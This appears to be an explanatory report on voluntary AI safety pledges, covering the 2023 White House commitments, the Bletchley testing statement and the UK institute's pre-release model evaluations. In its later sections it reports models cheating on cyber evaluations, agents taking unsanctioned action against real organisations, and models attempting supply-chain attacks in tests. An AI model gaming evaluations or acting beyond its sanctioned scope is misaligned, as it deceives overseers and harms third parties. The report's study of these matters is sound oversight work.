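# Responsible AI pledges at government AI events and their effect on safety practice

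## What these pledges are and how to tell whether they work

Since 2023, governments have held large events on artificial intelligence (AI) at which states sign declarations and companies promise to develop and use AI responsibly. Some of the texts state broad aims in a page or two, while others contain promises to test a model or publish a policy by a set date. Signing is voluntary, and the texts set no legal penalty for breaking a promise.

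A recent example is the agreement that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) made with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. A company that misses this deadline breaks no law. By contrast, companies can be penalized for breaking the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, puts the largest penalties under it at $1.3 billion.

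### The kinds of text

A declaration is a text that governments sign to state shared aims, and it creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government or to the public, with no legal penalty written into it. Most companies that make these promises at government events are developers, which build and train AI models. A user pledge is a promise about how to use AI that someone else built. It can come from an individual or from a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services.

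Most of the developers' promises concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available at the time. Many of these promises are about pre-release testing, in which a government institute or another outsider examines a model before its public release. Others are about safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. A safety framework normally includes risk thresholds, which are levels of danger or capability at which the policy requires the developer to act.

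The main events since 2023 are these:

| Date | Host and place | Text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United States, Washington | Eight voluntary commitments to the White House | Seven companies, 15 by September 2023 and 16 by July 2024 |
| November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the European Union |
| May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom, Seoul | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at the summit, others later |
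| February 2025 | France, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 states and international bodies, without the United States and the United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | China, Shanghai | Safety commitments of a Chinese industry alliance | Chinese developers |
| February 2026 | India, New Delhi | Summit declaration, with separate company promises | States; developers for the company promises |
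| September 2026 | United States, Washington | White House Accord | Six companies |
| December 2026 | King Charles III, London | Dumfries House Principles | Companies helped to draft them; formal signature doubtful |

The last row shows that it can be hard to establish even who signed a pledge. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that the companies agreed to the ten principles. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) adds that none of the companies formally signed, but Freedom Bunker reposts news and is a weak source for this claim. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the drafting, did not intend the principles as a system of regulation.

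### Four questions for every pledge

Texts this different need a common test, and four questions supply one.

1. What act did the signer promise, and by when? A company either hires an auditor by 31 December or it does not. "AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design", one of the Dumfries House Principles, has no date, and two fair-minded people could argue indefinitely about whether a company had met it. Small differences of wording matter here. In the December announcement the six companies "will aim to" have a committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027, which is a looser promise than the one about the auditor.
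2. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor whom the company pays, a government institute, the press, or nobody.
3. What follows if the company does not do it? The consequence need not be a fine. An association can expel a member, a regulator can step in, and bad publicity can cost customers. Some pledges simply run out. AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a promise to curb AI's risks to elections, at the Munich Security Conference in 2024. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it.
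4. Did the company already do it? Prior practice is what a company did before it made the promise. A developer that had outside testers on contract before it promised outside testing has promised to carry on. That can still be worth something, since a public promise makes it more awkward to stop, but the promise did not bring in the testers.

### Why "the company does it" is not enough

Suppose a developer promises in July to let outsiders test its next model, and they do so in September. The developer has kept its promise. Whether the promise made any difference depends on what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The developer may have planned the tests in spring because a large customer wanted them, or because it expected a law to require them.

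Comparing signers with non-signers can show whether a pledge works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If careful companies sign because the pledge requires no change from them, signers will look better than non-signers even when the pledge has no effect. Conversely, companies with poor records may sign for cover, which economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as one of the standing problems of self-regulation, along with moral hazard (members take the credit and skimp on the work) and free riding.

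Self-reporting makes both problems worse, because the people who know what a company did usually work there. Even the scoring of companies on their 2023 promises to the White House is based largely on what they chose to disclose.

Comparing companies that signed AI pledges with similar companies that didn't is nearly impossible, because most of the leading Western developers signed the same texts within months of each other. The chemical industry allows a better comparison. Many chemical firms stayed out of a large voluntary programme, and a separate law required both members and non-members to report their pollution.

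### The chemical industry's test case

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it. The codes told firms what to do but set no pollution targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to the firm. Each year members graded their own progress and their chief executives signed the results, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel persistent offenders but expelled nobody through the 1990s.

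King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this changed anything. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox added up each facility's chemical releases, weighted by toxicity, to get its total emissions, *E*. They then predicted emissions from the facility's size using *E\** = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*², where *s* is the number of employees, fitting the equation separately for each sub-industry and year. The standardized difference between *E* and *E\** is the facility's relative emissions. A positive value means the facility is dirtier than predicted for its size and sub-industry.

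Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier by this measure, larger, better known or in a dirtier line of business. Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox urged caution about any claim that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

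The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those ten years, so a member could have published an honest and impressive record of reductions after joining. Yet King and Lenox found that members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. They suggest that the programme may have drawn unfriendly attention to the firms outside it, in which case some of its benefit would appear in the comparison group. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

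Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They needed something that made a firm more likely to join but had no effect of its own on pollution at the plant under study, such as pressure on the firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join, and all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. Any change in pollution at the Louisiana plant associated with the New Jersey pressure is then a fair estimate of the effect of membership.

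On that estimate, plants of member firms raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants of non-members. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years. The method assumes that what Dow learns from a clean-up in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana. That assumption is slightly awkward because the programme was promoted as a way to share know-how. A second set of instruments, based on which firms belonged to the association before the programme existed, does not depend on it in the same way.

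The uncorrected figures make the programme look much more effective. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with a smaller sample, reports that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year for members and 2.6% for non-members before correction. After correcting for who joined, the draft found no average reduction attributable to the programme.

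Accidents showed the opposite pattern. In the raw numbers members did worse, with an accident in 1.59% of plant-years against 1.12% for non-members. After a similar correction, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a cut of 69%. This estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10% level, and when the same researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Still, both methods found a reduction. A plausible explanation for why the programme cut accidents but not pollution is that the pledge worked where firms already had a reason to act. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and much of the gain comes from managers paying attention. Cutting emissions takes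 capital investment, and firms got little back for it because several of the chemicals on the register were unregulated.

Outside checks do not appear to have repaired the programme. In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), and from 2005 members had to be certified by outsiders. A study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 found no discernible effect of certification on emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). A study of 1,136 facilities over the same years found no significant effect on accidents (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). These results don't rule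 out a small benefit, and some firms may have improved before the deadline. But a certifier can only check what the code asks for, and if the revised code still set no emission levels, a plant could pass without becoming any cleaner.

King puts more weight on outside pressure. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he argues that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and on impartial evaluation. The usual example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its private assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

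### The case for pledges

Voluntary programmes may still work in some cases. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe mixed research, with some studies of other pollution programmes finding real reductions. They say the main attraction for officials is that such programmes need no act of Congress. A government can gather promises in weeks, which matters a great deal in AI, where the leading product may be only a few months old.

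The second attraction of pledges is flexibility. After the 2010 BP oil spill, a US national commission recommended that offshore drillers copy Responsible Care, arguing in part that firms know more about their own risks than regulators do. The same argument applies with some force to AI developers, whose methods change faster than rules do. The drawback is that firms allowed to choose their own methods can often set their own targets too, as chemical firms did under Responsible Care.

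Pledges also cross borders more easily than statutes. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" the promises that companies had made in Washington. Within months, it reached governments with no power over American firms.

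The remaining argument for pledges is that they can serve as first drafts of laws, though they may also be used in place of laws. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who read the chemical association's once-confidential papers and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The Biden administration presented AI companies' voluntary commitments as a step towards rules. When it published the first of them on 21 July 2023, it also announced that it was preparing an executive order and intended to seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

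## Washington 2023: eight promises to the White House

The companies agreed to the July 2023 promises as a stopgap. They intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its three pages contain eight commitments:

1. Test new models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts deliberately try to make a model do harm. The tests should cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
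2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other labels that let people tell when a picture, video or recording came from an AI system.
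6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on AI's risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support training for students and workers.

Some of the promises are much more specific than others. The commitment on model weights includes measures that a company either has or lacks, such as limiting access to people whose job requires it. In the commitment on societal risks, companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, and any large technology company could cite something it does toward them. None of the eight has a deadline, and the White House appointed nobody to check whether companies kept them.

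### Who signed, and what they signed

*Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists the seven companies that made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product, Apple Intelligence.

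The White House changed which models the commitments covered between the first two rounds. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* applied them to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

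If Adobe released an image generator that beat its previous one but fell short of OpenAI's best, the September wording would commit it to red-teaming the model and reporting on it, while the July wording would not. The change was almost unavoidable because few of the eight new companies were likely to release a model stronger than everything on the market. Under the July terms, they would have promised to be careful with models they might never build.

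Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model that is weaker than the company's best, even if far more people use it. The word "current" is unclear. If it means current at signing, both versions cover almost every later flagship model. If it means current at each new model's release, the July wording covers only models that surpass every existing model in the industry.

The September text also has escape clauses that the July text lacks. Red-teaming has to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", the list of risks applies only where relevant to what the model can do and how people use it, and companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. These clauses are reasonable for Salesforce or Palantir, which mostly sell software to other businesses. But the September promise covers more models and requires less for each one,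 and neither text makes clear whether the first seven companies adopted the new wording.

### Turning the promises into scores

The White House never reported on whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 signers against the text of the commitments. Some figures differ between versions of the study. The company and group averages below come from the version in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and the item-by-item scores come from the longer version, which has the full tables.

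Wang and colleagues first divided the commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment. Each indicator was a yes-or-no question based on the commitment's wording. They then wrote a criterion for scoring each indicator, since the White House had not said what would count as keeping the promise.

The researchers counted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, blog posts, policies and the reports that accompany new models, and excluded leaks and press coverage. They read the main documents by hand and used an AI search service to find more, asking it what each company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023. They scored each company on its flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

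Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had taken the action being scored, and 0 otherwise. The two researchers disagreed on 117 pairs, which the whole team settled by discussion.

The indicator on insider threats illustrates the scoring method. In the commitment on model weights, companies promise a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The programme is meant to catch employees who try to steal a model. The scoring criterion requires only that the company "implements insider threat detection programs in relation to their models or AI services". It does not require the programme to be robust or consistent with how the company protects its other secrets.

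Even so, Anthropic was the only company to earn the point on evidence, because its safety policy mentions an insider risk programme. Salesforce got 0. It sells insider threat detection to customers but published nothing showing that it uses such a programme to protect its own AI systems. OpenAI also got 0, with the note "No evidence found". The source column beside the note lists an article headlined *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*, but under the study's rules a press report could not earn the point. Palantir got 1 without any evidence, because Wang and colleagues did not regard it as a frontier model developer and gave it full marks on weight security by default.

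### What the companies scored

Together, the companies earned 256 of the 480 points. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The commitments differ as much as the companies do:

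| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarks and labels | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |

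The study's best-known finding is that companies did badly on protecting model weights. Its abstract gives a mean score of 17% for this commitment, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but its tables give 22.9%, with ten at zero. The difference comes from marks that Palantir received by default. Counting Palantir as a zero lowers the mean to 16.7%, while excluding it, because it had little to protect, gives 17.8%. On all of these counts, companies scored lowest on this commitment, which is one of the more concrete ones.

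Watermarking scores are high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got their points automatically. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall mean falls from 53% to 47%.

The scores also depend on how many sentences the White House wrote on each subject. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, while rewards for finding flaws account for only two. Weighting the eight commitments equally gives a mean of 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google, but OpenAI still ranks first and Apple last.

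### The Frontier Model Forum and the early signers

Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The six highest scorers were the six signers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of the most advanced models. These six averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

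These two patterns overlap almost completely, because six of the seven July signers were members of the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. So there is no sign in the scores that signing early helped a company that stayed outside the Forum, though one company is very weak evidence.

Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring itself. Members earn points on two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they are members. Without those two, the gap shrinks from about 34 points to about 30. Most of the gap remains because members also published more evidence on the other indicators.

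It is unclear whether the Forum caused any of this. It may be useful, since its technical reports are partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. But its founders were already the leading developers of frontier models, with safety researchers on staff and a habit of publishing long reports, so they would probably have scored well without it. Wang and colleagues reason similarly about the July signers. Early and later signers both had more than 15 months before the cut-off, and the researchers suspect that the promises were a better fit for the early signers' business.

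The Forum itself is perhaps the best candidate for an effect of the pledge. Its four founders promised the White House that they would "establish or join a forum", and they established one the same month. The timing is equally consistent with the pledge having prompted the Forum and with the companies having already been preparing one when they made the promise.

### What a zero means, and what a one means

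A company that doesn't disclose its practices gets the same score in this study as a company that does nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reports. Disclosure is an especially poor measure of security, because companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their models. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing too much. This is a fair argument that companies could disclose more, but it doesn't show whether the ten companies that scored zero leave their weights unprotected, and it seems unlikely that all of them do.

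The scores could also be too high. The researchers took companies' descriptions of their own work at face value, so a company could earn points for a programme that exists mainly on paper. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company was doing something else that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

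A yes-or-no score also hides large differences in quality. OpenAI earned the point for external red-teaming with a standing network of outside experts who help assess risks. Stability AI earned the same point for taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Wang and colleagues chose simple scores to minimise judgement, and they published the reasons for every score so that others could grade differently.

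The scoring still involved judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of pairs, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Assuming each scorer said yes at about the rate shown in the final table, kappa is roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51, which most researchers would call moderate. A difference of one or two indicators between companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI, with 25 indicators, and Apple, with four, is far too large for scorer disagreement to explain.

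This evidence does not show what the promises changed, because every company in the sample signed and nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before the first promise, so anything a company did that spring could count towards a pledge it had not yet made. Scale AI's point for helping with society's problems rests partly on an announcement from 2022.

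A company may therefore have scored 83% without changing its practice, or 40% after changing it a lot. The study is much better evidence of what companies had shown the public about their practice by the end of 2024, which was only about half of what they had promised.

An earlier check reached similar conclusions. On the first anniversary of the promises, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reports. Her check has the same weakness because it relied on the companies' own answers.

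### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for governments that collect promises of this kind.

Wang and colleagues' first recommendation is that a commitment should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They had to decide for themselves what evidence would count for all 30 indicators, so companies could reasonably dispute their scores. For example, Salesforce had publicly claimed credit for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security holes, but the researchers gave it no points because Salesforce had not said that the scheme covers its AI systems.

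They also want commitments that fit each company, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that barely trains models to guard model weights. They cite a better example from the same administration, the 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

Finally, they want promises that the public can check, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The report would state what the company did for each commitment and, ideally, what it would have done anyway. Companies are not impartial on that last point, but a dated list of changes would let outsiders compare it with what the company had published before. Anthropic already keeps a web page listing the actions it has taken on each of its commitments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the other large developers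 do the same.

### After the change of administration

The scores stop on 31 December 2024, about three weeks before Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed binding requirements on some developers. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments "were not undone".

The promises outlasted the administration that had collected them and had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". They had no office to close or budget to cut, so their survival required nothing of anyone. On paper the commitments last until regulations on the same issues replace them, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations would count or how many of the eight subjects they would have to cover. A company that quietly stopped keeping a promise could argue that some law had already replaced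 it. The White House next asked developers for safety promises in September 2026, and five of the six companies that signed had also made the 2023 promises.

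## Bletchley Park 2023: a declaration and an offer to test models before release

The White House collected its promises in 2023 without appointing anyone to check them. Just over three months later, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park and launched its own institute to test AI models. The summit also produced a declaration by governments about the risks of AI and a separate statement about testing models. Fewer governments endorsed the statement, alongside a group of companies.

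### Who endorsed what

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. These governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

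Getting the United States and China to accept the same description of the danger was an achievement, but the declaration only encourages developers to act and does not require them to do anything. No company is a party to it. The closest it comes to a deadline is a statement that the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul that May. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

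The testing statement came a day later, on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and ten company names. Google and Google DeepMind belong to the same group, so there were nine companies. Seven had made the July promises to the White House, and the other two were Mistral AI and xAI. China did not take part.

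Officials described what these participants had done in three different ways. In the statement itself, they "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. On the cover page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they "have agreed to collaborate". A UK government press release (2023) announced that they had "agreed a ground-breaking plan". The statement is the chair's summary of a meeting, so it has participants and no signatories. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, before release or at any other time, which is much less than a reader of the press release would have expected.

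In a clause of the statement that mattered three years later, governments also recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that means the United States. Another clause protects the responsibilities of governments in countries where people use the models, which gave Britain a reason to test American models but no right to do so.

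### The first year of testing

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as its contribution to the testing plan. The institute's first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers and started testing models before release, according to progress reports on its blog.

At first the institute had very few unreleased models to test. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four leading developers had not given it access before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter, naming the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and saying that only London-based Google DeepMind had given access. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful publicly available language model. The Center concluded that the commitments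 had fallen through. That is fair to the way ministers had presented them, but the three companies had not broken the statement as worded, because it did not commit them to anything so definite.

Access improved once institutes and companies made specific arrangements. On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. The American institute also reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year. The two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, both describing tests done before release. Within about eight months, two of the three companies that had kept the British institute waiting had given it access. No post title on the institute's blog up to late October 2026 announces a pre-release test of a Meta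 model, though the institute publishes only part of its work.

Later arrangements in Britain followed the same pattern. In September 2025 the institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

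### What the institute tested, and when

The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out. An institute that cannot demand a model cannot hold one back either, so it could not have delayed any of these releases:

| Model | Did the test come before release? | What the institute published |
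|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Yes, with the US institute | Joint evaluation, November 2024 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Yes, with the US institute | Joint evaluation, December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes, on an early version | Tests for misaligned behaviour, November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Yes, by the institute's account | Cyberattack results, April 2026 |
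| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Results came 25 days after release | Simulated attacks, 28 September 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No, Anthropic withheld it | Nothing before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Unclear | Cyberattack results, 1 December 2026 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a good example of what these tests involve. Researchers first gave the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. They then had it attack a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which they estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude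 Opus 4.6.

The same researchers could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. They concluded that it could at least attack small, weakly protected businesses once it was inside their networks, and they told organisations to install updates and tighten access controls. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and, according to The Decoder, was offering it to only about 50 companies. Publishing the results therefore gave everyone else some warning while few people could use the model.

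GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because the institute's published finding points the opposite way from OpenAI's. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

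Both findings can be true, because coding tasks inside OpenAI are very different from a simulated cyberattack, and a model might behave better in one setting and worse in the other. Still, this is the clearest example of what an outside tester adds, since someone who read only the system card's summary would have had a more favorable impression of the model. The second result became public 25 days after the release.

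OpenAI's own policy held Astra back before September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged the model to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The institute may have influenced such decisions privately. The UK government says that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Fixing a weakness before release is a benefit even if the launch date doesn't change. But the evidence for this benefit comes mostly from the government that runs the institute, and outsiders can't check it without a list of what each company changed.

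### Tests that wear out, and tests that go wrong

The tests are starting to become too easy for the models. The institute spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, the hardest it had made. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, and that GPT-6 Astra also solved it. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said. As with Mythos Preview, the network had no defenders, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off.

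Two further problems affect how far the results can be trusted. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up post in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident. Asking companies for their most dangerous models, with the safeguards off, exposes a government to some of the risk it wants to measure, and by October the institute had tightened the security of its test systems.

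### What the institute had that the declaration lacked

The declaration created no office, but the institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, when the institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it tests. By October 2026 the institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the American body's budget as about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

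Much of that money buys computing power, which testing needs in large amounts. In the simulated attacks, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and its results were still improving at that limit. A tester who can only do short runs will therefore underestimate the model. AI Tech Connect, a weak source, reports that the institute at first relied partly on the developers' own online services and later moved its research to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. If so, the institute now depends less on the companies for computing power, though it still needs them for access to the models.

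Testing open-weight models needs nobody's permission, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. China's absence from the testing statement did not prevent this assessment. The drawback is that outsiders normally get an open-weight model only on the day of its release, when nobody can take it back.

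### Other countries' institutes

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which makes their results easier to compare. The institutes also meet as a network, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, to work on common methods.

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. Its budget is small, and it gets some of its tests from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of these, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed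 with the centre to see how models handle requests that could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI, which signed the 2023 White House pledges, is therefore helping a government write its tests.

Australia kept the word "safety" in its institute's name. In May 2026 it agreed with the British institute to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. This agreement is narrower than the 2024 one between Britain and the United States, which also covered access to models. Australia has no leading developer of its own, so shared methods may be all it is offered.

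### Seventeen days in 2026

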